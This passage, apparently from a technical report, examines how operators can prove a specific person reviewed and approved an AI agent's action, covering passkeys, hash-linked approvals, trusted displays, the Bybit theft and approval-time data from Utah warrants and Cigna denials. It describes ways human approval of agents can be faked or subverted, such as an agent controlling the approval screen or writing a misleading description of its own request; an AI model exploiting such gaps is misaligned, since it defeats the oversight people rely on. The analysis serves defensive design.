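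Synced passkeys fall in between. The phone may protect the key well, but the key can also leave it through a cloud account, a local network or a manual export. Syncing lets Chen keep the key after losing the phone, but the verifier now has to consider who could restore Chen's cloud account and who else uses Chen's tablet. The attestation is also less useful, because it describes the device that created the key, and a different device may have signed the wire. Schrock and *Agent Authenticator*, a November 2026 design for AI agents' credentials, both recommend that approvers use keys that stay on one device.

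In the third case, the operator holds the key. Chen logs in and clicks a button, and the operator's server signs with a key it stores for Chen. The W3C standard allows keys to be stored on a server, so the signature can comply and show "yes" for both presence and verification. But the operator could have made the signature without Chen, so the record is hardly better evidence than a click logged in a database the operator can edit. It would be better for an independent company to hold the key, since a forgery would then require that company's help or a break-in there.

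*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent may control the approver's computer, no protocol can guarantee human approval without a trusted device that is beyond the agent's reach and can attest to its own key. The paper explicitly excludes the question of whether the approver engages with a request or rubber-stamps it.

### Shared PINs, borrowed keys and double identities

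Even with the best hardware, a verifier can't tell who touched the device. Suppose Chen gives an assistant the PIN before going on vacation. The assistant's approvals will have the same flags as Chen's. Fingerprints don't necessarily help because, as W3C points out, some devices let several people enroll theirs. The verifier needs other evidence. For example, if the company's travel records show Chen was on a plane without internet access when the signature arrived, somebody else probably made it.

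Chen could also lend the key itself to a deputy. Breckenridge and colleagues observe that only a biometric check on every approval would prevent this. An ordinary fingerprint reader isn't enough, because it accepts any finger enrolled on the device. The operator would need its own record of Chen's fingerprint to confirm a match. Passkeys deliberately keep biometric data with the user, so a break-in at the service can't leak them. A company that wants stronger proof of identity therefore has to collect sensitive data about its approvers, which may be worthwhile for multimillion-dollar wire transfers but is hard to justify for routine requests.

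A coerced approver is still the right person, using the right device and entering the right PIN. The standard has no flag for a signature made under threat. Requiring a second approver in another city makes coercion harder to arrange, but the record of Chen's own signature will still look normal.

The two-person rule also fails if one person controls both accounts. W3C acknowledges that one person may have access to several accounts, and a device stores passkeys by service and account. A single security key can therefore hold the passkeys for both accounts and produce two valid signatures with two different public keys. Attestation probably won't reveal that the signatures came from the same device, since two units of the same model often return statements that look alike.

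Operators can stop one person from enrolling the same device under two approvers' names. During enrollment, the server can send the device a list of existing keys, and a device that already holds one of them will refuse to create another. W3C intends the list to stop people from registering the same device twice on their own account, but an operator could also include the other approvers' keys. Someone with two devices could still enroll under both names, so whoever runs the directory has to establish that the names belong to two people, for example by checking both against payroll records and meeting each person.

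### Per-action signing for AI agents

In 2026, hardware makers began to offer devices for approving agents' actions. Yubico added a signing feature to its YubiKey security keys in firmware version 5.8. An article on the website of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, dates the release to July 21.

An ordinary passkey wraps whatever it signs in authenticator data, so only software that supports passkeys can check the result. According to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*, the new extension signs exactly the bytes it receives, and any program that supports a common signature algorithm can verify the signature. Each signature takes one touch. The extension suits contracts and software releases, and Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* lists "Agentic approval" among its uses.

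But leaving out the authenticator data also removes the flags, the counter and the domain hash. Instead, the signing key has a rule for whether it requires a touch or a PIN. Yubico's programming documentation shows that software sets this rule when it asks the device to create the key, and that the key's attestation records it. Someone with only the document, the signature and the public key can't tell whether the device required a touch or a PIN. An operator that uses the feature for approvals has to keep the attestation too, or the record will show less about the person than an ordinary passkey signature does.

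The feature also lets a service derive any number of public keys from one device, and nobody who sees two of them can tell that they are related. This prevents shops and agencies from tracking the holder of a digital identity card by a shared key, but it also means a verifier can't tell whether both signatures in a two-person approval came from the same YubiKey. The operator would need to record which original key each derived key came from.

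This is still a preview. Yubico warns against using it in production and expects the algorithm to change before general release. The company has proposed it for the next version of the W3C standard.

Some of the publicity goes well beyond the specifications. The article on the FIDO Alliance's site describes a touch as proof that a human "consciously authorized" a specific action. On Yubico's site, Kaul, an identity-management executive at IBM, and a co-author describe a workflow in which an IBM agent proposes an action and a policy engine determines whether it needs a person's approval. If it does, the login service Auth0 sends the approver the details, such as a $500,000 transfer to a named vendor, and the approver taps a YubiKey. Kaul and the co-author conclude that a "specific, verified human" authorized the action. Sending the approver the details is sensible, but under W3C's definitions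 a tap shows only that somebody was present, and linking it to a specific human depends on the directory.

Approving a single action doesn't require new hardware. In *Agent Authenticator*, the agent's requests go through a separate program that holds the agent's keys and signs a record of each action. If the record is flagged as having specific human approval, it must also contain a signature over its hash, made with the approver's ordinary passkey. A verifier should check that signature rather than rely on the flag, because the program sets the flag but can't make the signature without the approver's device.

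The design also grades how well the agent's own key is protected, with a software key as the lowest grade and a trusted execution environment as the highest. For example, a service could require an agent to have both a hardware-held key and a human's approval of the specific release before publishing software. The design's author has not yet built a full implementation, and the threat model excludes an approver who knowingly approves something harmful.

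## Tying the approval to the action and to what the approver saw

Even if Jordan Chen did touch the device, a signature over a random challenge doesn't show an outsider which request it was for. Schrock's draft instead computes the challenge from the wire transfer itself, so anyone who holds the record can repeat the computation and check whether the result matches the challenge Chen's device signed.

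This is very strong evidence of what Chen signed, but it is much harder to get evidence of what Chen saw, because somebody else controls the software that displays the words on the screen.

### Writing the wire in one form

A hash function works on characters and takes no account of what they mean. Two programs can store the same wire with the fields in a different order, or with extra spaces, and get unrelated hashes. They first need a canonical form, which is a single agreed way to write each action. Schrock uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, an existing set of rules for JSON, a common text format for exchanging data. The rules sort the fields by name, remove the spaces between them, and fix how programs write numbers and special characters. Chen's wire comes out as follows, except that the real text has no line breaks:

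```
{"action_type":"wire.release","ep_version":"1.0",
"initiator":"ep:entity:agent-recon-7",
"parameters":{"amount":"2400000.00",
"beneficiary_account_hash":"sha256:...","currency":"USD"},
"policy_id":"ep:policy:wires-over-100k@v12",
"requested_at":"2026-06-09T17:21:04Z",
"target":{"resource":"wire/8841","system":"treasury.example"}}
```

The record contains the beneficiary's account number only as a salted hash, because many people may handle the record. The software mixes a random value, the salt, into the number before hashing it, so that nobody can recover the number by hashing every possible account. A verifier who wants to compare the account with the supplier's invoice therefore needs the number and the salt as well as the record.

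Even with sorting and spacing fixed, "2400000.00" and "2400000" are the same money with different hashes, because the amount in the sample is text. The operator therefore needs a fixed convention for amounts. A worse problem is a document with two fields called "amount". One program might read the first and another the last, so Chen's screen could show one figure while the bank paid the other, under one valid signature. Schrock requires software to reject such documents, as well as fractional numbers and integers above 2^53 − 1, beyond which many programs round.

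### From the wire to the signature

Once the wire is in canonical form, the approval takes four steps:

1. The software hashes the canonical text with SHA-256. The result is the action hash.
2. It puts the action hash into a second document, the authorization context, along with the conditions of the approval.
3. It writes the context in canonical form and hashes that too. The result is the context hash.
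4. The browser puts the context hash into the client data as the challenge, and Chen's device signs as it would for a login.

In symbols, with ‖ again joining two strings of bytes:

action hash = SHA-256(canonical action)

context hash = SHA-256(canonical context, which contains the action hash)

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data, which contains the context hash))

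The context is where the operator records what the approval is for and how long it lasts. These are its main fields in Schrock's sample:

| Field | Value for Chen's wire | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Action hash | Begins 9f2c | Identifies the exact wire |
| Policy hash | Begins 77ab | Identifies the exact version of the approval policy |
| Audience | payments.example.com | Names the system that may act on the approval |
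| Nonce | At least 128 random bits | Makes each request to each approver unique |
| Authorization instance | At least 128 random bits, the same for both approvers | Shows that both signatures belong to the same attempt |
| Approver | jchen-controller, with two approvals required | Says whose signature this should be and how many the wire needs |
| Validity | 17:21:05 to 17:36:05 UTC on June 9, 2026 | Gives Chen fifteen minutes |
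| Display hash (optional) | Begins 4a8e | Identifies the text that the screen was supposed to show |

The policy needs a hash as well as a name because a company can rewrite a policy without renaming it. If the company changes who must approve large wires at 17:23, a signature that Chen gave under the old version no longer counts. The authorization instance stops someone from pairing Chen's signature from an abandoned attempt with a colleague's signature from a later one. Schrock requires the authorization instance to come from the payment system or another component that the payment system trusts, not from the software that routes the requests.

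### Changing one digit

Suppose somebody edits the record after Chen signs, changing the wire amount to $2,500,000. The edit changes one character of the canonical text, which on average flips half of the 256 bits of the action hash. A verifier who recomputes the hash from the edited text finds that it doesn't match the action hash in the context.

The forger can put the new action hash into the context, but then the context hash no longer matches the challenge in the client data. If the forger also replaces the challenge, the device's signature fails because it covers the client data. The forger can only succeed by getting a new signature from Chen's key.

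When a check fails, the verifier knows that the record and the signature don't match, but needs another copy of the request to find out what changed, such as the amount.

The signature also protects only what the operator chose to include. The sample action doesn't refer to the supplier's invoice. If Chen approved the wire because the account matched the invoice, and the operator later produces a different invoice, the signature can't be used to prove which one Chen saw. The operator could easily avoid this by adding the invoice's hash to the action.

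The wire that the payment system sends must also match what Chen signed. In Schrock's strongest arrangement, the payment system checks the signatures against the wire before releasing it and refuses if they don't match. In a weaker arrangement, a separate program between the agent and the payment system makes the check, and an operator who controls that program's code can bypass it. In the weakest, the wire goes out whether or not the signatures match, and they serve only as a record. Schrock requires each receipt to state which arrangement applies, though his own reference software doesn't do so yet.

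Agent software often lacks this protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents and, by their reading, none produced an approval record that a third party could verify. They were able to measure whether an action could still change after approval in eight of the systems, and in four of those it could.

### Single use, expiry and signed refusals

Chen's signature will still pass the mathematical check next year, so other rules have to limit how it can be used. Without a single-use rule, someone could use one approval to pay the supplier twice. Schrock has the payment system accept the authorization and mark it as used in a single operation, so that two copies arriving together can't both succeed. This works only among systems that share one list of used approvals. A receipt alone can't show that no other system has accepted the same approval. The audience field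 reduces this risk because any other system that follows the rules will detect that the approval wasn't meant for it.

Approvals should expire because Chen's judgment depends on what Chen knew at the time. If the supplier calls at 17:40 to report that someone has broken into its email account, an approval from 17:24 shouldn't still release the money. Expiry also stops an operator from collecting approvals in a quiet week and using them later. The payment system has to check the expiry time against its own clock before it pays.

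The time is harder to check afterwards, since Chen's device didn't sign the 17:24:40 in the sample record. Schrock warns that a time asserted by the signer doesn't rule out backdating by someone who obtained the key later. A verifier who needs to know the order of events has to ask for independent evidence, such as a timestamp from an outside service.

Chen can also sign a refusal. In Schrock's draft, a refusal is as attributable as an approval, and it permanently ends the attempt. If the system kept only approvals, the operator could ask Chen again after a refusal and show the verifier only the approval. The word "denied" has to be part of what the device signs, because if the device signed the same bytes for both answers, the operator could pass off a refusal as an approval.

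The agent can file the same wire again as a new attempt, and may have good reason to, such as a corrected invoice. The new request will have a new time and therefore a new action hash, so a search by hash would miss earlier refusals of the same payment. A verifier looking for those refusals should compare the amounts and the actual account numbers.

### Dynamic linking in payment law

European payment law already has a similar rule. An ordinary one-time code isn't tied to any transaction, so a code that a customer types to pay an electricity bill could in principle authorize a different payment. Technical standards from 2018 require dynamic linking for remote payments. As Kodathala and colleagues summarize the rule, the code must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both during authentication, and a change to either must invalidate the code. They treat the rule as a template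 for approving agents' actions.

The payment rule covers only two facts, the amount and the payee, while Chen's signature in Schrock's scheme covers every field of the action. These are probably the facts that matter most for a wire transfer. A request to delete a database has neither an amount nor a payee, so someone has to decide which facts about the deletion the approver must see.

The payment rule is stricter in another respect, because it covers what the payer sees as well as what the code commits to. A valid receipt in Schrock's basic format is evidence only of what the signature commits to. His draft requires the approver's software to show the action faithfully, but the signature can't prove that the software did so.

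### A device that signs what it doesn't show

Kodathala and colleagues point out that in an ordinary passkey ceremony, the device signs the challenge but doesn't display it. Many security keys have no screen, and the challenge is a hash that Chen couldn't interpret. Chen instead reads a web page, which may come from the operator.

Cryptographers call the missing property "what you see is what you sign". Kodathala and colleagues write that it fails whenever the party controlling the display gains from a mismatch between what is shown and what is signed. The classical remedy is a trusted path, a connection from trusted code to the person's eyes that nobody else can alter. Schneier's small computer with its own screen was one such proposal. The problem is more immediate with AI agents, because the agent often controls the chat window or terminal in which it asks for approval.

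An approval screen can fail the test even if everything on it is correct. Kodathala and colleagues require that any two different actions produce different approval cards. A card that shortens account numbers to their last four digits breaks this rule, since two accounts can have the same ending. The salted hash in Chen's wire does distinguish between accounts, but if a program displayed only the signed text, Chen couldn't compare the hash with an invoice. The program also needs the account number and the salt, and it should show the number only after confirming that the two produce the signed hash.

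Schrock sets out three safeguards, each stronger than the last. The approver's software must build the display from the exact action it hashed, never from a separate description. For high-value policies, the display template becomes part of the policy, so the policy hash covers it. Above a threshold the company sets, the amount and the beneficiary must also appear on a second surface that the operator doesn't write to. For example, the payment system could send them straight to Chen's phone. If the verifier distrusts the operator, the second surface gives more assurance than the other two safeguards, because the operator may have supplied the software meant to follow the template.

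Schrock's format also gives the agent up to 280 characters to explain its request. In the sample, agent-recon-7 writes that the wire exceeds its limit and that the beneficiary is new. Chen's signature covers this statement, so the agent's stated reason is on record if it later turns out to be false. But someone who has manipulated the agent can choose the words, so the approver's software has to show them as plain text, apart from the payment details, with a label saying that nobody has verified them. Every approver must get the same statement, which makes it harder to tell them different stories.

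### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, controlled the wallet and released funds only after several designated people signed. The signers reviewed transactions in a web interface made by another company, Safe.

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, said in a post on X the same day that the transaction was supposed to be a transfer to another of Bybit's own wallets. He said all the signers saw the correct destination address on a page with Safe's web address, but the message they signed changed the logic of the smart contract that controlled the sending wallet. Safe later traced the disguised transaction to a compromised computer belonging to one of its developers, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

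A verifier would have found real keys, authorized signers and valid signatures over the transaction that the blockchain carried out. Better hashing wouldn't have helped, because only the information on the screen was wrong. Having several signers didn't help either, because they all relied on the same interface.

Zhou doesn't say in the post how closely anyone looked. But a signer who read the page carefully enough that they would have caught a wrong address on it made an honest error based on false information, which isn't rubber-stamping. To find the mismatch, someone had to read the signed data by another route, in a form that a person can interpret. This is the best argument for a second surface like Schrock's, as long as it gets its data from a different source than the first.

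### Android's protected screen

Google has built a trusted display into some phones. *Android Protected Confirmation* (Danisevskis, 2018) introduced it as the first feature of its kind in a major mobile operating system. When an app asks for a confirmation, the phone gives control of the screen to a small program that runs in the trusted execution environment, outside Android. According to Google's *Protected Confirmation*, the confirmation can be trusted with a high degree of confidence even if an attacker has taken over Android or its kernel, the core of the operating system.

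Google's *ConfirmationPrompt* describes the exchange between the phone and whoever needs the approval, such as a bank. The app first creates a key that can only sign confirmed messages, and the bank checks the key's attestation. For each transaction, the bank sends a nonce and the app supplies the text to display. If the user approves, the protected program returns a message that contains the text and the nonce, and the key signs it. The bank must compare the text with what it expected, because the text is the only part the user approved.

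For Chen's wire, this would put the amount and account number into the signed data as readable text, with hardware evidence that the same text was on the screen. That would be much better evidence than a passkey signature over a hash. Malware that controlled the phone could still prevent an approval by blocking the dialog, but it couldn't produce one.

Google's *Protected confirmation implementation* forbids overlays and screen sharing. It also cancels the transaction if the full text doesn't fit on the screen, so it can be used to approve a wire transfer but not a long contract. The confirmation dialog may also be unavailable when accessibility services are running, so an approver who uses a screen reader may need another method.

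Google's documentation is inconsistent about what the signature proves. The implementation guide first promises a guarantee that the user "has read and confirmed" the transaction, but later says the aim is to give the user "a chance to read" the message, which is the most any display can do. The guide requires the buttons to stay inactive for at least one second. That gives people time to react to an unexpected dialog, but hardly anyone could check an account number against an invoice that quickly. *Android Protected Confirmation*, Google's guide for app developers, describes the signed data as including the text "that the user saw", which still assumes that the user looked.

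The feature hasn't caught on. Google (2023) announced a pilot with the bank UBS on Pixel phones and hoped to form an industry alliance. A later change to Android's code marked the feature as deprecated, meaning it was due to be phased out. Johnson, in *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, explained that each phone maker had to maintain a lot of its own display code inside the trusted environment, which was expensive, and that few app developers used the result. Johnson conceded that the more widespread alternatives were less secure. Another engineer, Bires, then reversed the change in *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, saying this fixed an inadvertent partial deprecation, which doesn't address either of Johnson's complaints. In February 2026, Google's reference page for the feature still had no deprecation notice. A company could use the feature today,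 but it would have to choose its approvers' phones carefully and be ready for the feature to disappear.

### Secure Payment Confirmation

A web browser can do part of this without special hardware. Under W3C's draft standard *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), the browser, instead of the website, shows the payment and asks the user to agree. The browser then adds the payee, the amount and the payment card or account to the client data, so the passkey signature covers them in readable form. A malicious website can't skip the dialog or alter the data.

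W3C also objects to the method that Schrock's draft uses. It argues that putting payment details into the passkey challenge misuses that field, which exists to prevent replays. Every bank would also have to invent its own format, and the browser wouldn't display any of the details. The replay objection is weak against Schrock's design, because the context contains a fresh nonce, so its hash is as hard to predict as a random challenge. The display objection is sound, because a browser that receives Chen's context hash has nothing to display.

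Under the standard, the bank still has to check the signed details, because the merchant supplies what the browser shows. W3C gives the example of a merchant who tells the bank that a purchase costs $100 but has the browser show $1. The customer agrees to $1, and the signed data include that figure. The bank will catch the merchant if it compares the two amounts, but not if it checks only the signature. Likewise, a company that uses the standard for its own approvals has to compare the signed details with the payment it is about to send.

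The verifier also has to trust the browser, because the signed payment details reflect what the browser reported. Someone who controlled the browser could make it report that it had shown details it never displayed. The standard even includes a mode for automated testing in which the browser skips the dialog and acts as if the user had seen and accepted the details.

Bybit's signers relied on a tampered web page, the kind of danger the standard addresses. But the standard wouldn't have fit their case, because its fields describe a payment and the message they signed rewrote a program. It also doesn't fit many of the actions that agents propose.

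As of July 2026, the text was a Candidate Recommendation Draft, which still needs two independent implementations before it can advance. WebDX's *Secure payment confirmation* lists support in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox or Safari, and a Chromium developers' notice, *Intent to Ship*, confirms that Firefox and Safari haven't implemented it. Chrome and Edge share most of their code, so they probably don't count as independent. When W3C announced an earlier version, the payments firm Entersekt said in an accompanying statement that the card industry's protocol for authenticating online payments already supported the standard.

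### Presentation evidence in the receipt

Schrock's draft instead lets the operator attach evidence of the display to the receipt. The display hash in the context commits Chen's signature to a particular text. In one version, the program that showed the request also signs a statement about what it displayed. The verifier regenerates the display from the signed action, compares the hashes, and checks the program's signature with a key the verifier chose to trust beforehand. Without that last condition, an operator could write its own display program and vouch for it.

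The check can fail because the evidence is missing, does not match the action, or comes from a source the verifier has no reason to trust. The evidence is optional unless the verifier's policy requires it, so a receipt without it can still be valid.

Earlier revisions of the draft went further, claiming that the receipt alone proved a faithful display at the moment of signing. Schrock withdrew this claim after Arun Thallapelly, who is working on a related proposal, pointed out that nobody can verify this afterwards unless the evidence includes the displayed text. The current draft states that even successful presentation evidence doesn't prove that the text reached the physical screen, that the operating system was sound, or that the person understood the action or legally consented to it. To find out whether approvers read what they sign, Schrock suggests drills that they agree to in advance,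 using deliberately mismatched displays.

The verifier can therefore establish what text a trusted program reports having displayed, and that this text matches the wire. At Bybit, such evidence from the compromised interface would have been useless, but a separate, uncompromised program working from the signed transaction would have revealed that it differed from what the interface displayed.

### Cards that the agent doesn't write

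The easiest improvement is to stop letting the agent describe its own request. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 AI models, but no people, as approvers. They reported that the models refused 30% of bad requests when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw a card generated from the actual request. With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled bad ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

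The models read whatever they receive, so the result suggests that the generated card contains the information needed to refuse. It doesn't measure how often a controller with forty requests waiting would read the card. An operator should probably adopt generated cards anyway, because a person who reads the request can't catch a problem that the agent left out of it.

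## Finding bulk approval from counts and times

Even accurate cards are of little use if Jordan Chen approves forty in a minute. No single record would reveal this, because each approval has a valid signature over the right action. But a verifier who has all of Chen's approvals can count them and compare the total with the hours Chen worked.

### Lists, mandates and rapid signing

The simplest way to approve in bulk is to sign a list. The operator's software puts fifty payments into one document, and Chen's device signs it once. If the record includes the list, the verifier can count the payments on it. But the operator could issue a separate receipt for each payment, containing the signature and proof that the payment was on the list. Each receipt would then look like an individual approval. The verifier can detect this by comparing receipts, because all fifty contain the same signature.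 If Chen had approved the payments one at a time, the nonce in each request would have made every signature different.

A standing permission is one approval that covers many later actions within stated limits. Agent payments often depend on these, since a shopping agent is little help if its owner must confirm every purchase. In Google's AP2 protocol for agent payments and Mastercard's related Verifiable Intent specification, the permission is called a mandate, a signed statement that can specify, for example, what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. A verifier can recognize a standing permission because it contains limits instead of one exact payment. The permission doesn't show how often the agent later used it, so the verifier also needs the payment log.

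A standing permission isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, because Chen may have thought hard about the limits. But it is evidence only about the limits. If the agent makes 300 payments under one mandate, the company needs some other record to support a claim that Chen reviewed each one.

Chen can also sign many requests individually but very quickly. Fifty approvals then take fifty touches, but a person can tap a key every second or two without looking at the screen. Each record passes every check, so the verifier can't detect the problem from any single one. To detect it, the verifier needs all of Chen's approvals, with reliable times. If the operator hands over only half the records, Chen will seem to have had twice as long for each.

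### The most time anyone could have spent

People have a limited number of working hours, so the number of decisions they sign puts a ceiling on the average time they gave each one:

average time per decision ≤ (approvers × working seconds per approver) ÷ decisions signed

Suppose three controllers each work eight hours and together sign 2,400 approvals in a day. They have 3 × 28,800 = 86,400 seconds between them, or an average of 36 seconds per approval. If each payment needs two approvers, the verifier should count each payment as two approvals, because two people had to review it.

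An average can hide a few long reviews among many short ones, but the same total time limits how many long reviews there could have been. If company policy requires a phone call to the supplier that takes at least five minutes, the three controllers had time for at most 288 calls that day. For at least 88% of the approvals, then, the person who signed didn't make the call.

The verifier should estimate working hours generously, because the operator will probably dispute them. Payroll records are a reasonable start. If someone says Chen worked through the night, the verifier can redo the calculation with 24-hour days. A claim that fails even then is false, provided the counts are right.

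A low ceiling on the time per approval is strong evidence against careful review, but a high ceiling is hardly evidence that review took place. If Chen signs ten approvals in an eight-hour day, the ceiling is 48 minutes each, but Chen may have spent 47 of those minutes answering email.

Even a low ceiling can refute only claims about the approver's own time. If a clerk has already phoned the supplier, Chen might need just ten seconds to read the clerk's note. The record should then show that the clerk did the checking, and the verifier should ask for evidence of the clerk's work. Reviews can also be quick when requests share most of their content. If fifty payments come from one contract, Chen can read the contract once for half an hour and then check each amount in a few seconds. The review could be good even though it averaged less than a minute per payment.

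### Which times to trust

To learn more than a daily average shows, the verifier needs to know when Chen signed each request. A passkey signature carries no timestamp, so the verifier has to work out a range. Chen's device must have signed after the server issued the challenge, because the challenge contains a random value that didn't exist until then, and before the server logged the result. The time between these two events is the most Chen can have spent on the request before signing, assuming Chen hadn't seen it earlier in some other form.

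Both times usually come from the operator's own clock. An operator accused of rubber-stamping benefits from a longer interval, and can produce one by recording an earlier start or a later finish. Without outside evidence, a verifier should trust a short interval more than a long one, because the operator had little reason to fake a short one.

An operator that wants to prove a long interval could use two outside services:

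1. When the operator sends Chen the request, a timestamping service signs the request's hash along with the current time. This proves that the request existed by then.
2. When Chen is ready to approve, the server issues the challenge and includes a random number that an independent service has just published. Nobody could have known the number earlier, so Chen's device can't have signed earlier.

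The time between the two is a minimum that the operator can't inflate by changing its clocks, but it doesn't show that Chen opened the request at the start of that period.

Because requests wait in queues, signing times can be misleading. Suppose twelve requests reach Chen at 9:00, and Chen signs all of them between 9:14:00 and 9:14:50. The time to sign is about fourteen minutes for every request, which suggests careful review, but the signatures are only about four and a half seconds apart, which suggests carelessness. Neither figure is a fair measure of review time, because Chen may have read all twelve requests before signing any. The verifier can safely conclude only that Chen had 890 seconds for twelve requests, an average of at most 74 seconds each.

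It helps to record when the approver opens each request, as long as software that the verifier trusts does the recording. Few systems seem to do this. The Utah courts have one that does, and it produced the most detailed public data on how long people take to approve things.

### The Utah warrants

American police often need a warrant, a judge's permission, to search a home or a phone. An officer sets out the facts in an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it establishes probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. The judge is supposed to be an independent check on the police. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a *Harvard Law Review* article, analyzed 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers filed through Utah's electronic system between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges reviewed them.

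The officer fills in a template and submits it, and the system alerts the judge on call. The judge logs in and clicks on the application. The review time runs from that click until the judge approves or denies the application, so it excludes time in the queue. It includes anything else the judge did while the application was open, so it is an upper limit on reading time. De Figueiredo and colleagues know of no other state that records when the judge opens the file.

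The times, in minutes and seconds, were short:

| Outcome | Applications | A tenth took at most | Half took at most | Three quarters took at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding applications that officers withdrew. With those included, the rates are 90% and 97%.

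Electronic filing probably didn't cause the haste. Researchers who watched 84 warrant proceedings for a 1985 study found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds.

### Did the judges read the affidavits?

The median approved affidavit was 979 words long. An average adult reads nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, so would need just over four minutes to read it. Judges probably read legal documents faster, so the paper also tests speeds of up to 650 words a minute. Even at that speed, a substantial share of the approvals were too quick for the judge to have read the whole affidavit. The paper concludes that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

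Longer affidavits should take longer to read, but the correlation between length and review time was only 0.069, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it seems, because a few extreme values can distort this kind of correlation, and some approvals took as long as 43 hours, presumably because the judge left the file open. After controlling for the type of case, the judge and other factors, the analysis found that every 600 extra words added about a minute.

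The medians for different crimes also suggest that longer affidavits took longer to approve. In the appendix, de Figueiredo and colleagues report that approval took about two minutes in motor vehicle cases, where the median affidavit had 663 words, and nearly four minutes in vice cases, where the median was 1,392 words. Both rates are between 330 and 370 words a minute, which is quick but believable for a trained reader.

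Judges and academics who saw early versions of the results raised several objections, and the authors tested most of them:

- **Templates.** Warrants for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers are nearly identical and urgent, since alcohol leaves the blood. Without them, the median approval time rose from 2:50 to 3:11.
- **Near-copies.** Officers sometimes file almost the same affidavit for several suspects. Leaving out close matches lowered the median slightly, to about 2:39.
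- **Second attempts.** A judge who has already read an application may only need to check the correction. The median for first submissions alone was 2:53.
- **Standard wording.** Judges can skip passages such as the account of the officer's training. The authors used a language model to isolate the facts of each case, and the correlation between length and time was still close to zero.

The last test also produced a figure that favors the judges. The factual part of the median affidavit was only 465 words, which an average adult can read in about two minutes. A judge who took the median time of 2 minutes 50 seconds could therefore have read a typical set of facts carefully if they skipped the rest. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the law expects a judge to read.

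Conversations before the review are harder to rule out. If an officer phones and explains the case before the judge opens the file, the recorded review time doesn't include the call. The authors understand from judges that such contact is relatively rare, and that judges seldom hand applications to clerks. Some judges also reported that the software had thrown them out mid-review. The authors found no sign that this restarted the clock, but say their data probably wouldn't have shown it.

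The best defense of the quick approvals is that experienced judges can pass routine applications quickly and slow down when something looks wrong. Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, which is consistent with this, but some of the extra time may have gone into giving the reason that the system requires for a denial. Judges also got faster by about thirteen seconds for every year on the bench, which could reflect either skill or boredom.

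None of this explains the fastest approvals well. The study looked separately at 1,863 warrants that judges approved within a minute, leaving out drunk-driving cases and second attempts. These affidavits were about as long as the others. The median time was 43 seconds and the median factual part had 438 words, which comes to about 610 words a minute for the facts alone. People can scan for particular words at that speed, but they can't weigh an argument. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a nighttime search in which police could enter without knocking. The justification was nearly 2,700 words long, so reading all of it in that time would have required about 3,500 words a minute. Unless the judge already knew the case, a full review was not possible.

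The researchers also read some of the approved warrants, which provides evidence that review times alone can't. In a random sample of 231, they found several with very thin grounds for a search. Among 40 that judges had approved within a minute, one, approved after 39 seconds, authorized police to seize "[a] rose gold iPhone" without specifying whose it was. This is good evidence of rubber-stamping as well as speed, because the reason to refuse was visible in the warrant and the judge didn't notice it.

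Nobody knows how long a proper review should take, as the authors acknowledge. Langer, who reviewed the study for the online journal Jotwell in December 2025, notes this gap too but still finds their concerns persuasive. Comparing judges with one another is a partial substitute for a known review time. Within one district, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest on applications that should be similar on average. It is hard to believe that they all applied the same standard of review.

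According to the authors, judges were shocked to hear that any review took less than a minute. The authors suspect that nearly all judges overestimate the time they spend on reviews. If so, an approver's own estimate is poor evidence, even when the approver is honest.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The health insurer Cigna provides a more extreme case. In March 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, along with the diagnoses for which it will pay for each one. When a claim doesn't match the list, software marks it for denial. In many states, a doctor has to review a claim before the insurer can deny it on medical grounds, so the software sends the marked claim to one of Cigna's medical directors. The doctor is the approver, and the action that needs approval is a refusal to pay.

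Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed the denials electronically in batches, without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said signing a batch of fifty took ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each. Company documents showed over 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

At that rate, all of Cigna's doctors together would have spent 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours, on the 300,000 denials. One person works that many hours in about two and a half weeks.

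The article doesn't explain how Cigna arrived at 1.2 seconds, but the counts allow a separate check. One medical director reportedly denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, or 576,000 seconds, which leaves at most 9.6 seconds per claim. Working around the clock for thirty days would leave 43 seconds. The article also gives two-month totals for three doctors that add up to about 264,000 denials, which leaves at most 13 seconds per claim at the same full-time hours.

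The verifier wouldn't need leaked timing data for this calculation. Cigna tracked how many PxDx cases each doctor handled and sent the doctors monthly scorecards, so the company already had the counts.

Whether 9.6 seconds is enough time for a review depends on what the review was supposed to include. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine patient records, consult the coverage policy and use their expertise, which nobody can do in ten seconds. Cigna describes a narrower task in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which summarizes both sides' positions in a lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The company says that the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information that came with the claim. A doctor who knows the policy by heart might compare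 two codes in less than ten seconds, but it is hard to believe that anyone could do so in 1.2 seconds.

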